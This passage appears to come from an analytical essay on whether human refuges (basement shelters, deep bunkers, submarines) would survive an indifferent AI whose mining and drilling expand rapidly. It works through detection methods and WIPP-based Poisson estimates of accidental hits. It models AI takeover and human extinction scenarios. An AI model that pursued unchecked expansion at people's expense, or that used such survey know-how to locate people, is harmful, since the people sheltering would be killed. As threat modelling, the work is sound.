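The 100-metre grid would find only about one basement shelter in a hundred. A five-metre grid would find nearly all of them, but it would need 6 trillion readings, which would take a million machines 160 years. If the number of machines doubled every year, they would finish in about seven years, whereas mining that grew at the same rate would take 15 years to strip the top ten metres of land.

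Satellite gravity maps cover the planet, but they resolve only features hundreds of kilometres across. From an orbit 400 kilometres up, the sphere's effect is 16 million times weaker than from 100 metres. NASA is developing a quantum gravity sensor for testing in orbit no earlier than 2030, according to *Quantum sensing for NASA science missions*, but a better sensor can't make up for much of that loss. Aircraft fly closer, but their motion swamps small signals. *Advances in Portable Atom Interferometry-Based Gravity Sensing* gives errors of 1.7 to 3.9 milligal for a 2020 flight campaign over Iceland, which is hundreds of times the sphere's effect at 100 metres. For now, a gravity survey fine enough to show a refuge has to be done on the ground.

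### Gravity surveys in the field

The organisation that would enforce the nuclear test ban treaty has run some of the most relevant field tests, because its inspectors have to look for cavities left by secret underground explosions. Gaya-Pique, Motschka and colleagues, in *Results of 2022 and 2023 OSI Field Tests for Non-Seismic Geophysical Techniques*, describe a gravity survey above the Channel Tunnel, where two rail tunnels 7.6 metres wide run 90 metres below a farm in Kent. The team took readings at 47 points, 20 metres apart, and found a dip in gravity consistent with the tunnels. Two empty tunnels of that size should weaken gravity by nearly 30 microgal, about three times as much as the sphere would at the same depth, because a tunnel's effect fades only in proportion to distance.

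Small hollows are much harder to find. Britain has many hundreds of old mine shafts whose exact position nobody knows. They are typically two metres across, and according to *A portable magneto-optical trap with prospects for atom interferometry in civil engineering*, existing gravimeters can find them only down to a depth of three or four metres.

Quantum sensors might extend that range. Veryaskin and Tobar (2021), in *Can Traditional Terrestrial Applications of Gravity Gradiometry Rely Upon Quantum Technologies?*, asked why these sensors had not replaced conventional instruments after about 30 years of work. Stray, Lamb and colleagues (2022), in *Quantum sensing for gravity cartography*, reported the first outdoor detection of a tunnel with a quantum sensor. Their sensor drops two clouds of rubidium atoms, one a metre above the other, and uses laser pulses to compare how fast they fall.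 Ground vibrations affect both measurements equally, so subtracting one from the other removes most of the noise.

The team moved the sensor in half-metre steps along an 8.5-metre line above a utility tunnel, two metres by two, that runs under a road. The tunnel's signal was eight times the noise. They located its centre to within 19 centimetres horizontally, but could only place its depth between 1.3 and 4.2 metres. The researchers knew the tunnel was there and had used building plans to predict a signal of about 150 E. Their sensor's uncertainty after ten minutes was 20 E, more than ten times the effect of the sphere at 100 metres. They expected practical instruments to become 10 to 100 times more sensitive within five to ten years, and an improvement close to 100-fold would be enough to detect the sphere.

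In *Detection of subsurface structures with a vehicle-based atom gravity gradiometer*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) describe putting a similar sensor in a minivan in Wuhan. They had noticed an underground entrance in a small wood and suspected an air-raid tunnel. A conventional gravimeter had shown a single dip in gravity of about 150 microgal, but the new sensor showed two. When the building's managers let the team in, they found a basement room beside a water reservoir, both with roofs less than a metre down. The team had estimated the water's depth from the gravity data at 1.81 metres, and the measured depth was 1.85 metres.

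In the laboratory, the Wuhan sensor reached a precision of 0.49 E after about two hours, enough to detect the sphere at 100 metres. Two surveys of the same points in the wood differed by an average of 14.6 E, and a gentle breeze rocked the van enough to interrupt the work.

### Seismic waves

A seismic survey sends vibrations into the ground, from a hammer, a vibrating machine or an explosion, and records the echoes. Sound travels at about 5 kilometres a second in granite and 0.34 kilometres a second in air. Where granite meets the air inside a hollow, the boundary reflects all but about a ten-thousandth of the energy that reaches it.

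A refuge still has to be big enough to show up in a seismic survey. Seismic waves vibrating 100 times a second are 50 metres long in granite, and features smaller than about a quarter of that blur together. Faster vibrations show finer detail but die out sooner. Oil companies use these surveys to map layers several kilometres down, but a refuge at that depth would have to be enormous to appear.

At the Channel Tunnel, where softer rock makes the waves shorter, the treaty team recorded waves that had scattered directly off the tunnels. Results were poorer in the Austrian Alps, where the caves were 5 to 15 metres across and 40 to 350 metres deep, about the dimensions of a modest bunker. Gaya-Pique and colleagues report only "some indications" of a deeper cave in the seismic data.

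Distant earthquakes and the constant background tremor of the ground can also supply the waves, and Koivisto, Brodic and colleagues (2025) used both in the same two tests. Mining machines across the planet would produce plenty of both tremor and blasting. The receivers are getting simpler too, as a fibre-optic cable can record vibrations along its whole length. CTBTO's *Enhancing On-site Inspection Capabilities* describes a first trial for treaty inspections in October 2025, with two 400-metre cables above Slovak caves, though the method needs more testing before inspectors rely on it.

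Unlike an empty cave, an occupied refuge vibrates at a steady frequency day and night because of its fans or generators. Seismometers close enough to detect this vibration would give much better evidence of people than an echo would.

### Electrical and magnetic surveys

In an electromagnetic survey, prospectors run a changing current through a coil on the ground or under an aircraft. The coil's magnetic field induces currents in anything underground that conducts electricity, and a receiver picks up the weaker field those currents produce. *AI Hunts*, by the founders of the exploration company KoBold Metals, compares the method to a beach metal detector.

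How deep an electromagnetic survey reaches depends on the rock and the frequency. At 100 cycles a second, the field falls to about a third of its strength after about 1,600 metres of dry granite, but after only 160 metres of wet clay. Resolution worsens with depth, and a target a few hundred metres down usually has to be at least tens of metres across to be detected.

An electromagnetic survey would hardly detect an empty cave in granite, since air and dry granite are both poor conductors. A bunker is much easier to detect because it contains steel, which conducts at least a billion times better than granite. Its reinforcing bars, pipes and cables are often joined into loops through which induced current can flow. A power cable or pipe running up to the surface is easier to detect than the rooms it serves. Steel also distorts the Earth's magnetic field. By a common rule of thumb, a thousand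 tonnes of steel 100 metres down would change the field at the surface by perhaps 30 nanotesla, and magnetometers on aircraft routinely detect changes of 1 nanotesla.

Surveyors can also push current directly into the ground between metal stakes. In the Alps, this method revealed the shallow caves as patches of high resistance but did not detect the deep ones. *E-field-ratio telluric techniques applied to cavity detection for OSI operations*, an older report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, found that a related electrical method could detect a cavity even when the survey line did not pass over it.

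### Muons

Cosmic rays striking the upper atmosphere produce muons, particles that can pass through hundreds of metres of rock. About 10,000 arrive on each square metre every minute. Rock absorbs some of them, so a detector counts more muons from the direction of a hollow than through solid rock. The detector must be below or beside the hollow, because muons come only from the sky.

The best-known discovery by muon imaging is a void more than 30 metres long in the Great Pyramid of Giza. Morishima, Kuno and colleagues (2017), in *Discovery of a big void in Khufu's Pyramid*, found it with photographic films in a chamber 40 to 50 metres away, then confirmed it with two other kinds of detector. Only about 1% of the muons got through the stone, so each detector had to collect data for months. Procureur, Morishima and colleagues (2023), in *Precise characterization of a corridor-shaped structure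 in Khufu’s Pyramid*, later measured a smaller void as 9.06 metres long, 2.02 wide and 2.18 high, with an uncertainty of at most 17 centimetres.

Hidden chambers are harder to detect under a city than in a pyramid. For *Hidden chamber discovery in the underground Hellenistic necropolis of Neapolis by muography* (2023), Tioukov, Morishima and colleagues left films in a Naples cellar, 18 metres down, for 28 days. They found a hollow two to three and a half metres across, probably a Greek burial chamber, at a depth of about 8.5 metres. To recognise it, they first had to scan the known cellars and cisterns with lasers and calculate the muon count expected without an extra chamber.

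Surveys can be faster where tunnels already exist. *From Tunnel Overburden Reconstruction to Tidal Measurements via atmospheric muons* (Seo, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that was driven along a Korean motorway at about 55 kilometres an hour and measured the thickness of rock above 47 tunnels, from 3 to about 150 metres. In an undersea tunnel, the team's newer detector counted 1.72% fewer muons for each metre that the tide rose. Allowing for the greater density of rock, an empty room two metres high in the rock above would raise the count by about 9%.

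The number of muons falls quickly with depth. *Real-time portable muography with Hankuk Atmospheric-muon Wide Landscaping* (2024) reports that an earlier run by the same project recorded four possible muons in 22 minutes at a depth of 700 metres. Muons would be of little use to an AI in a first survey, because it would need a hole under every place it wanted to examine. Once it had a mine, detectors in the tunnels could show hollows in the rock above them.

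### Heat and gases from the air

A thermal camera measures infrared radiation from the surface, and from a low-flying aircraft it can distinguish patches less than a metre across. It can detect heat from a refuge only after that heat reaches the surface, and conduction takes about three years to carry it through 10 metres of rock and three centuries through 100. Warm air from a ventilation shaft reaches the surface at once, so on a cold night a camera is much more likely to find the shaft than the refuge.

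Gas sensors have the same limitation. A person breathes out about a kilogram of carbon dioxide a day, so 100 people produce roughly as much as the soil under a hectare of forest. Aircraft equipped to find power station plumes would miss that amount, but a drone hovering over the shaft would detect it because the gas all comes out in one place. Diesel fumes would be even easier to detect.

Visual searches help too. The CTBTO explains that treaty inspectors start by flying over an area, because a trained observer can spot disturbed vegetation or odd ground. Doors, access roads and heaps of excavated rock reveal a refuge even if no instrument could detect it through the rock.

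### Mineral exploration with AI in 2026

Prospectors now use AI mainly to decide where to look. The exploration company KoBold has one system that organises more than a century of public and private data and another that uses the data to suggest where unknown deposits might lie (Fortune, 2025). In April 2026 the company announced a $50 million search for lithium in the Democratic Republic of Congo (Krishnan, 2026). *KoBold's AI Is Reading Colonial-Era Drill Logs to Find Lithium* (Whitehead, 2026) describes the company's geologists working in the Congolese bush with satellite positioning and tablets connected to the AI.

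Other companies use AI to choose drill holes and to estimate what lies between them. Mishra's *Copper One begins AI-designed drilling at Majuba Hill in Nevada* (2026) reports the site's first AI-designed core hole, in June. In November, Fleet Space Technologies' *AI trained on ten million synthetic Earths outperforms conventional copper estimates* (2026) announced results from the Valeriano copper project in Chile. Training on simulated ground makes up for a shortage of real examples, because the full contents of every simulated deposit are known, whereas drilling reveals only a little of each real one. An AI could train itself to recognise bunkers in the same way, if it had any interest in them.

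*Earth AI strikes copper and gold where explorers gave up* (2026) describes a deposit of copper, gold and platinum more than three kilometres long in New South Wales, on ground that explorers first drilled in 1969 and dismissed as patchy. The company's model has marked 4,500 more targets. Prospectors can therefore miss a deposit of this size even after drilling into it, and a better model can find it half a century later. A later survey could likewise find a refuge that the first one missed.

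People still do most of the slow work. KoBold's copper project in Zambia is not due to start production until the early 2030s, according to SMM's *KoBold Advances Zambia Copper Project with AI Exploration* (2026). Robots could shorten such delays, but any one target on a map would still be among thousands that need a drill.

### Refuges in the records

In most of these field tests, the surveyors knew or suspected what was underground before they started surveying. The Birmingham team had building plans, the Wuhan team had seen an entrance, and a study of the site in Naples had already suggested that there were more burial chambers. Anyone looking for refuges would probably also start with existing written records.

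Most refuges are well recorded. A Swiss shelter appears on the plans of the building above it, and bunker companies keep lists of customers and delivery addresses. Secret sites leave less direct traces, such as orders for concrete and blast doors, electricity bills, and contractors' messages. A journalist exposed the Greenbrier bunker without surveying the hill. Digging the example sphere would fill about 450 lorries with 25 tonnes of rock each, and the work could appear in the images that commercial satellites have taken of nearly all land every day since the late 2010s.

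An AI that could run industry without people would presumably control the computers that hold many of these records, and it could read them in days. It would have ordinary reasons to read them, since old surveys show where ore is and building plans show where a heavy machine might break through into a basement. It could therefore discover a refuge by accident before taking its first gravity reading. Judging by the Congolese drill logs, even old paper records would probably be worth scanning.

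Records are weakest for refuges that had no formal plans. Britain's lost mine shafts show how quickly even industrial sites can disappear from records, and a natural cave has no construction plans at all. A family that dug a cellar by hand, paid cash and told nobody might leave no record of it. But refuges like these tend to be small and shallow, so they have little rock above them to conceal them.

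### Why a refuge on the map could go unrecognised

A gravity map can't tell a bunker from many natural features. A ball of rock with twice the radius of a spherical bunker, and one-eighth less dense than the rock around it, produces exactly the same gravity at the surface, so even a perfect gravimeter couldn't tell them apart. Seismic and electrical data would rule out the less dense rock, but a dry cave would still look much like an unlit, unwired bunker.

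Survey anomalies can be misleading. In 1986 a team found what looked like a hidden chamber in gravity data from the Great Pyramid and drilled three holes to reach it. They found only sand, and researchers who later reanalysed the data dismissed the idea of a chamber there. Morishima and colleagues were confident that the void they detected in the pyramid was real, but they could not say what it was for.

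A deliberate search combines many methods and takes a lot of work. In a 2014 exercise in Jordan, inspectors searched an area of 1,000 square kilometres for the site of a mock nuclear explosion. EARTH Magazine's *On-site inspections* reports that it took five weeks, more than 200 people and 150 tons of equipment. The world's land would divide into 149,000 areas of that size, and 10,000 teams working at the same pace would need nearly a year and a half to search them all. Even with this much effort, inspectors don't apply every method everywhere. According to *Current Status and Future Development of Geophysical Techniques for CTBT On-site Inspections*, they can first use aftershocks to narrow down the area, then use other methods to help examine the site.

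An indifferent AI has no explosion to investigate and no reason to run that kind of search. Its software would rank anomalies by their value for mining, and a hollow in plain granite would rank low. The AI might send a drill or drone to check a hollow in the path of a planned pit, because digging machines could fall in. People could live for years in a hollow far from any planned pit while it appeared on the map only as a small, unexplained dip in gravity.

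## The chance that drilling or digging hits a refuge by accident

Machines could break into a refuge that no survey had revealed, or one that appeared on the map only as an unexplained hollow. The fullest study of this kind of accident concerns nuclear waste. The US Department of Energy buries plutonium-contaminated waste from the nuclear weapons programme at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) near Carlsbad, New Mexico. The waste rooms lie about 655 metres underground, in a salt formation 610 metres thick (New Mexico Environment Department, 2026).

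The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has to certify that the site will contain its waste for 10,000 years. It expects no releases unless someone drills into the repository, because the salt isolates the waste so well. Nearly all the danger comes from inadvertent intrusion, the planners' term for drilling or digging into a sealed site without knowing it is there.

### Drillers who don't know

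The Code of Federal Regulations' *Consideration of drilling events in performance assessments* (2006) sets the rule for the calculation. Planners must treat drilling for resources as the most severe kind of intrusion and assume that it happens at random times and places. They must use the drilling rate from the past 100 years in the surrounding Delaware Basin, an oil and gas region in New Mexico and Texas, and assume that drilling methods never change. They can leave out anyone who digs for the waste itself.

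Markers at the site or old records might warn off future drillers, but writing is only about 5,000 years old, and nobody can promise that people will still understand a warning in the year 9000. Van Luik, Patterson and Kirkes explain in *Influencing Future Exploratory Drilling Rates* that federal rules let planners rely on markers and records for several hundred years at most, and never as a complete safeguard.

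The assumption is deliberately pessimistic. Congress banned drilling from the surface of the site, a square four miles across, and the EPA (2025) expects the ban to continue after the repository closes. Oil companies know where the repository is and already work around it. Some of their wells start outside the boundary and turn sideways to reach oil and gas more than 1,800 metres beneath one part of the site.

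An indifferent AI might know exactly where a refuge was and drill there anyway. The same calculation of the chance of a hit applies whether the AI is indifferent to the refuge or unaware of it, as long as the position of each hole doesn't depend on the position of the refuge. The calculation would fail if a survey showed the hollow first and the AI steered away to protect its drills.

### Counting random hits

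Suppose drillers hit a refuge λ times on average over some period, and the period is divided into n slices so short that two hits in one slice are practically impossible. Each slice has a λ ÷ n chance of a hit, whatever happened in earlier slices, so the chance of no hits in all n slices is (1 − λ ÷ n)ⁿ. As the slices get shorter, this approaches e^(−λ), where e is about 2.718. If the average is one hit, the refuge therefore has a 37% chance of not being hit at all.

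The chance of exactly k hits is

λᵏ × e^(−λ) ÷ k!,

where k! means 1 × 2 × … × k. Mathematicians call this pattern of independent random events a Poisson process. It has no memory, so at a constant drilling rate, a refuge that has escaped for 1,000 years is no safer next year than one that opened yesterday.

When the Department of Energy applied for certification in 1996, its records showed 10,804 holes in the Delaware Basin at least as deep as the repository. The basin covers about 23,100 square kilometres, so a century of drilling had produced 0.468 holes per square kilometre. At that rate, 10,000 years of drilling would produce 46.8 holes per square kilometre.

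EPA's *Consideration of Drilling Events in Performance Assessments* (1998) reports that the most likely number of resulting hits on the waste was five, with a probability of 0.1715, and that the chance of no hit was 0.0041. Both figures fit the formula if λ is about 5.5, since e^(−5.5) = 0.0041 and 5.5⁵ × 0.0041 ÷ 120 = 0.17. The Department gave 14 as the largest possible number of hits. A Poisson process has no maximum, but it would produce 15 or more hits in only about six futures out of 10,000.

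An expected 5.5 hits implies a target of roughly 12.6 hectares. This calculation includes two periods of protection that the Department assumed. There would be no drilling for the first 100 years, while guards watched the site, and drilling at 1% of the normal rate for the next 600 years, because of markers and records. The EPA refused to allow the reduction for markers and records. Without it, the expected number of hits rises only to about 5.8, because 600 years is a small part of the 10,000-year period.

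### Why the assumed rate has tripled

In the 1990s, some members of the public told the EPA that a rate of 46.8 boreholes per square kilometre over 10,000 years was too low, given how much drilling was already under way. The EPA answered that the figure followed the rule. By the 2014 application the rate had risen to 67.3, and Van Luik and colleagues reported that planners then expected an average of eight hits. The Department of Energy's *Waste Isolation Pilot Plant Delaware Basin Monitoring Annual Report* (2024) gives a rate of 141.6 for the year to August 2023. At that rate, a 12.6-hectare target guarded for the first century would be hit about 18 times on average, and its chance of never being hit would be about one in 50 million.

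None of this rise comes from the EPA's 2022 change to the formula. The old version, which the Department of Energy's *Delaware Basin Monitoring Annual Report* (2022) still used, divided the number of deep holes by the basin's area and scaled the result up to 10,000 years. The new version allows for wells with incomplete paperwork, some of which may be shallow. For the 2023 count of 33,737 holes, the old formula would give 146.0, so the new formula lowered the rate by about 3%.

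Paperwork distorts the timing. The count rose by 3,034 in 2022, although companies completed only 469 wells that year. Much of the jump was probably a backlog, because the EPA had complained that the Department treated wells with no recorded depth as shallow until their documents arrived. The long-term trend is still clear, since the count grew by about 220 a year between 1996 and 2005 and about 1,700 a year between 2013 and 2023.

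The assumption that drilling methods never change has also proved wrong. In 1996 the Department reported that drillers in the basin seldom used horizontal drilling because it cost too much. Now 95% of the rigs running in the Permian Basin, the larger region that includes the Delaware Basin, are drilling horizontal wells.

Because the official rate is a 100-year average, it also rises slowly during a drilling boom. Companies completed 1,174 deep wells in the year to August 2023. At that pace, they would drill about 508 per square kilometre over 10,000 years, 3.6 times the official rate. The Department recalculates the official rate every year, and the rule requires an up-to-date figure in its next application, which the EPA expected by November 26, 2026, according to the EPA's *WIPP News*.

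### A refuge of one hectare

At the 2023 rate, a refuge covering one hectare (0.01 square kilometres) would be hit an average of 0.0001416 times a year. The chance that it has been hit at least once reaches one half when the expected number of hits reaches ln 2, or about 0.69, because e^(−0.69) ≈ 0.5. If drilling stays constant, that takes 0.69 ÷ 0.0001416, or about 4,900 years.

If drilling grows, the expected hits have to be added up over time. Let r be the starting rate and T the doubling time. The rate after s years is r × 2^(s/T), and the expected number of hits by year t is

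∫₀ᵗ r × 2^(s/T) ds = (r × T ÷ ln 2) × (2^(t/T) − 1).

Setting this equal to ln 2 gives the time to an even chance of a hit:

t = T × log₂(1 + (ln 2)² ÷ (r × T)).

If drilling doubles every 30 years, t is about 205 years, compared with about 12 years if it doubles every year. The table shows a few other cases. In it, each borehole is a point, and the basement is the 5-by-5-metre shelter from the gravity calculations.

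| Refuge and starting rate | Constant drilling | Doubling every 30 years | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hectare, official 2023 rate | 4,900 years | 205 | 12 |
| One hectare, wells completed in the year to August 2023 | 1,360 | 150 | 10 |
| Ten hectares, official rate | 490 | 110 | 8 |
| Basement shelter, official rate | 2 million | 465 | 20 |
| One hectare, a thousandth of the official rate | 4.9 million | 505 | 22 |

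When drilling grows fast, a refuge's size makes little difference to how long it takes to hit. The basement is 400 times smaller than the one-hectare refuge and takes 400 times as long to hit under constant drilling, but only about nine years longer if drilling doubles every year. Machines would probably dig up such a basement before a drill hit it, since at that rate of growth they could strip the top ten metres of all land in 15 years.

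Yearly doubling also concentrates most of the risk in a short period. The chance that the one-hectare refuge has been hit rises from 5% after eight years to 57% after 12 and 96% after 14.

The official rate counts only holes at least as deep as WIPP, because shallower ones can't reach the waste. Many shallower holes could also hit a refuge 100 metres down. The basin has about 4,500 shallower holes on record, excluding those drilled to study the repository, so including them would raise the rate by at most 13%.

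Drilling in particular seems unlikely to double every year for twelve years. Oil drilling couldn't grow 3,400-fold in a basin with a limited amount of oil, so an AI would need other reasons to drill that much, such as prospecting for metals. If drilling levelled off at 100 times the 2023 rate, the chance of a hit would take a little over 50 years to reach 50%.

### From boreholes to pits

WIPP's planners never had to consider machines digging away 650 metres of rock and salt, because the rule makes drilling the most severe case. A pit differs from a borehole mainly in width. Treat each excavation as a square w metres wide and the refuge as a square s metres wide, facing the same way, and scatter the excavations at random. If together they remove a share f of the ground at the refuge's depth, the chance that at least one of them touches the refuge is

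1 − (1 − f)^((1 + s ÷ w)²).

The exponent accounts for the size of the refuge. An excavation removes a given point only if its centre falls within a square w metres wide around that point, but it touches the refuge if its centre falls within a square w + s metres wide. The table applies the formula to a refuge 100 metres wide. The boreholes are 31 centimetres across, the usual width of recent oil wells near WIPP where they pass through the salt.

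| Width of each excavation | One part in 100,000 removed | 1% removed | 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borehole, 31 cm | 65% | Practically certain | Practically certain |
| Shaft, 10 m | 0.1% | 70% | Practically certain |
| Pit, 100 m | 0.004% | 4% | 94% |
| Pit, 1 km | 0.001% | 1.2% | 57% |
| Pit, 10 km | 0.001% | 1.0% | 51% |

If pits are much wider than the refuge, the chance that one hits it is close to the share of the rock that the pits remove. If yearly extraction doubled every year from today's level, machines would dig out half of the top kilometre of land in about 20 years, and the refuge would have a roughly even chance of being hit by then.

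Per tonne of rock removed, a borehole is about 100,000 times as likely to hit the refuge as a very wide pit. This is why prospectors drill before they dig, and why an AI could drill into most large refuges while nearly all the crust was still in place.

The chance of hitting a refuge depends on the share of ground dug or drilled at the refuge's own depth. If machines strip the land evenly from the top, a bunker 500 metres down faces no risk from the digging until they reach it, and then they are certain to destroy it. In that case, depth only delays the bunker's destruction.

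### Refuges in barren rock

The Delaware Basin is one of the world's busiest oil regions, so its drilling rate is much too high an estimate for most refuges. A bunker in a granite mountain with no oil or ore might have a thousandth as much drilling around it, or none. If drilling stays constant, a thousandfold reduction lengthens the time to a hit from 4,900 years to 4.9 million. If drilling doubles every year everywhere, including in the granite, the same reduction adds only ten years, because ten doublings multiply the rate by 1,024.

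Drilling might not increase in barren rock while there was still ore elsewhere. If mining doubled every year, known iron ore would last about eight years. Suppose nobody drilled near the granite bunker during those years, and the AI then drilled there as densely as it would have been drilling in the Delaware Basin by that time. The bunker would reach an even chance of being hit only about five weeks later than if it had been in the basin from the start, because nearly all the drilling happens in the last few years.

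Building a refuge in barren rock such as granite would help far more if industrial expansion stopped before the ore ran out, because the AI might then never have a reason to dig there. For a deep bunker with long endurance, whether expansion stops that early is probably the most important assumption in the calculation.

It is also hard to know which rock is barren. A refuge is safe from drilling only if nobody wants anything in the rock beneath it, at any depth. Potash, a salt used in fertiliser, is the main thing people mine near the repository. The Department of Energy found none worth mining at the site itself, and the EPA describes the area as "barren" of it. But there is probably oil and gas much deeper. Recent wells around the site reach depths of 2.9 to 3.7 kilometres, and a vertical well drilled to that depth at the repository would pass through it.

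People sometimes drill into rock that contains nothing they want to extract. Oil companies run 62 wells around WIPP just to pump salty waste water underground. The Department of Energy also watches for geothermal projects, though it has found none in the basin. Hot granite can supply geothermal energy even if it contains no useful metal, so an AI that needed more power might drill into it.

Old mines are at the other extreme, since they lie in or beside ore. Van Luik and colleagues revived a 1982 proposal to protect WIPP by extracting the oil and gas beneath it in a controlled way. Future drillers would have less reason to come, and finding almost nothing in one well would discourage them from drilling another. An exhausted metal mine offers weaker protection, because miners return to old deposits when ore grades fall elsewhere and the remaining ore becomes worth mining.

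### Clusters and grids

Real drilling isn't random, even within one basin. The nine townships around WIPP cover about 840 square kilometres and had 29 of the 1,174 wells completed in the basin in the year to August 2023. Their density of new wells was about two-thirds of the basin's average.

When drilling or digging is clustered, more refuges escape than the Poisson formula predicts. If drilling were spread evenly over a region with 100 refuges, with an average of two hits per refuge, about 14 would escape on average. If the same number of holes were all drilled in half of the region, the 50 refuges there would average four hits each and nearly all would be hit, but the 50 in the other half would be untouched, so about 51 would escape in total. Mines are even more clustered than oil wells, partly because it's usually easier to extend an existing pit than to start another.

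Systematic exploration makes a hit more likely. A prospector who knows little about an area may drill on a regular grid. Drilling at random, with an average of one hole per hectare, has a 37% chance of missing a one-hectare refuge. Drilling the same number of holes on a grid 100 metres apart is certain to hit a square refuge of that size if it is aligned with the grid.

An AI might well drill grids over promising ground and ignore the rest. Refuges in the promising areas would then be in more danger than the random model suggests, and refuges elsewhere would be in less danger, at least until the AI reassessed which areas were promising.

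### When a drill comes through the roof

A pit that reaches a refuge will usually destroy it, but a borehole 31 centimetres wide might not, and it would be unlikely to hit anyone directly. If 100 people were spread over one hectare, a borehole drilled through that area would have about a half-percent chance of hitting one of them.

Drillers usually circulate a heavy fluid called mud through the hole to carry out the broken rock. If the drill broke into an air-filled room 650 metres down, about 49 cubic metres of mud would pour in from the hole, enough to cover a hectare of floor to a depth of five millimetres. The rig would pump in more until somebody noticed that the mud wasn't returning to the surface.

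A drilling crew might not stop even if it notices that it has hit something. At the Lincoln Federal #1 well in 1991, drillers lost their drilling mud at a depth of 393 metres and reportedly continued without it for another 150 metres. Ten wells have hit pressurised brine near WIPP since 1995, and the Department of Energy recorded that drilling continued at several of them. Its staff learned of six of the ten by talking to drillers in the field. Operators last answered its yearly survey in 2016. Automated rigs would keep better records, but there is no guarantee that anyone would act on them.

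Water is a more serious threat than mud. WIPP's planners model holes that pass through the repository into pockets of pressurised brine in the rock below. In 2002 one well in the area hit brine that flowed at 1,000 barrels an hour but had stopped two days later. Two full days at that rate would flood a one-hectare floor to a depth of about three-quarters of a metre. Groundwater from above could also flood a refuge below the water table. The occupants might be able to plug a hole of that width if they had cement and could reach it in time.

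Nobody seems to have estimated how often a borehole that hit a refuge would kill its occupants. If one hit in ten did, the cumulative chance of a fatal hit would reach 50% after 49,000 years if drilling stayed constant, about 305 years if it doubled every 30 years, and 15 years if it doubled every year.

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) can be drilled into several times and still meet its release limits. In the 2019 application, the calculated release at the one-in-ten probability level was about 7% of what the EPA allows. An occupied refuge would probably tolerate drilling less well, because people need dry floors and clean air and waste doesn't.

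The rule also lets WIPP's planners ignore whatever drillers do with a hole after drilling it, such as pumping in water to force out more oil. But a prospecting AI would drill to decide where to dig, so if the core from a hole through a refuge showed good ore, the AI would probably dig a mine there, which could do more damage to the refuge than the hole did.

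## Seawater processing, seabed mining and refuges at sea

A submarine, unlike a bunker, can move out of the way of a drill. Turchin and Green (2017), in *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe*, argue that nuclear submarines are among the best refuges available, partly because navies already have 130 to 150 in service. The reactor powers equipment that makes oxygen and fresh water from seawater, and designers have spent decades making these vessels hard to find.

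Cold seawater also carries off the heat of a submarine's reactor and crew at any depth, whereas hot rock keeps an unrefrigerated bunker within about a kilometre of the surface. Pressure limits how deep a submarine can go. Most can survive at about 400 metres, and Turchin and Green give a figure of 1,250 metres for the *Komsomolets*, a Soviet submarine with a titanium hull. Half of the ocean is more than about four kilometres deep, so submarines stay far above most of the seabed.

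### How long a submarine can last

Turchin and Green estimate how far refitted or purpose-built submarines could exceed the three months or so that today's can manage.

| Vessel | People | Endurance | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten of today's submarines | 1,000 in all | 3–4 months | Nothing extra |
| One old submarine, refitted | 100–300 | 6 months | $1 billion |
| One purpose-built submarine | 200–500 | 2 years or more | $2 billion |
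| One very large "ark" | 2,000–5,000 | 10–100 years | $20–100 billion |

Turchin and Green's estimate of six months for a refitted vessel looks low compared with their own calculations. An American Ohio-class submarine has a crew of 155 and carries 24 missiles of 59 tons each. Replacing the missiles with stores would make room for 1,416 tons, enough for five years at 5 kilograms per person per day. If each person needed only the 1.7 kilograms of a NASA food ration, the same space would hold almost 15 years of food. But the extra food wouldn't keep the submarine at sea longer, because Turchin and Green think it can go only about five years without an overhaul in port as marine life grows on the hull, metal corrodes and parts break.

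Turchin and Green expect submarines to help against engineered pandemics, fallout from cobalt bombs, nuclear winter and a brief period of extreme warming. But submarines may help only within a narrow range of severity, as with asteroids. Turchin and Green assume that submarines would determine whether humanity survives the impact of an asteroid about 10 kilometres across, and that each tenfold increase in size makes impacts 30 times rarer. On these assumptions, about 97% of impacts would be too small for submarines to matter, 3% would be in the useful range, and 0.1% would kill everyone anyway.

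Two of their cases involve AI. In one, a bounded disaster, a computer virus turns the world's robots against people, and a submarine waits in a remote ocean until the robots have no energy left and no factories to replace them. The other is "malicious artificial superintelligence", which they class with grey goo and runaway global warming as always too destructive for submarines to help. Like Beckstead, they don't consider an indifferent AI, whose machines wouldn't run down. If its economy doubled every year, a crew that surfaced after five years would find it 32 times larger.

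### What an AI could want from seawater

The sea contains fuel and metals, mostly at very low concentrations. The table shows the volume of water that plants would have to process to meet a year's demand if they recovered all of the fuel or metal in it. For the metals, the demand figure is roughly what people use now. For deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen that fusion reactors would burn, the figure is the amount needed to generate 20 terawatts, about the world's present energy use.

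| Substance | Amount in a cubic metre | Yearly demand | Water needed per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deuterium | 33 g | 2,500 tonnes | 2.4 m³ |
| Magnesium | 1.3 kg | 1 million tonnes | 24 m³ |
| Lithium | 0.18 g | 240,000 tonnes | 42,000 m³ |
| Uranium | 3 mg | 67,000 tonnes | 700,000 m³ |

The deuterium figure is based on an estimate by ITER, the international fusion project in France, that a 1,000-megawatt fusion plant would burn 250 kilograms of fuel a year, half of it deuterium. Extracting those 125 kilograms of deuterium would take about 3,800 cubic metres of seawater, or one and a half Olympic swimming pools. The other half of the fuel is tritium, which reactors would have to make from lithium. An older University of Western Australia leaflet, *The ITER project*, puts the cost of deuterium at around $1 a gram, so a year's supply for the plant would cost about $125,000.

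Ordinary crustal rock contains about 2.7 parts per million of uranium, according to World Nuclear News' *First yellowcake from seawater for US team*, or 900 times as much as seawater. An AI already grinding common rock for aluminium might get its uranium there. But the sea holds about 4.5 billion tonnes, over a thousand times the known reserves on land, according to Xinhua's *China seeks to expand extraction of strategic minerals from seawater* (2026). If fuel use doubled every year, a supply a thousand times larger would last only ten years longer.

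Chinese researchers have reported a much cheaper way to extract uranium from seawater. Hackaday's *Bipolar uranium extraction from seawater with ultra low cell voltage* (2025) describes an electrochemical method with an estimated cost of $83 a kilogram. Human Progress' *New way to pull uranium from water can help nuclear power push* compares this with about $205 for materials that soak up uranium, and says the researchers tested their method on about a litre of seawater at a time. A kilogram of uranium is spread through about 330,000 cubic metres of seawater. Lifting that much water by one metre takes about 930 kilowatt-hours, which would cost about $74 at eight cents per kilowatt-hour, nearly as much as the estimated $83 for the whole process.

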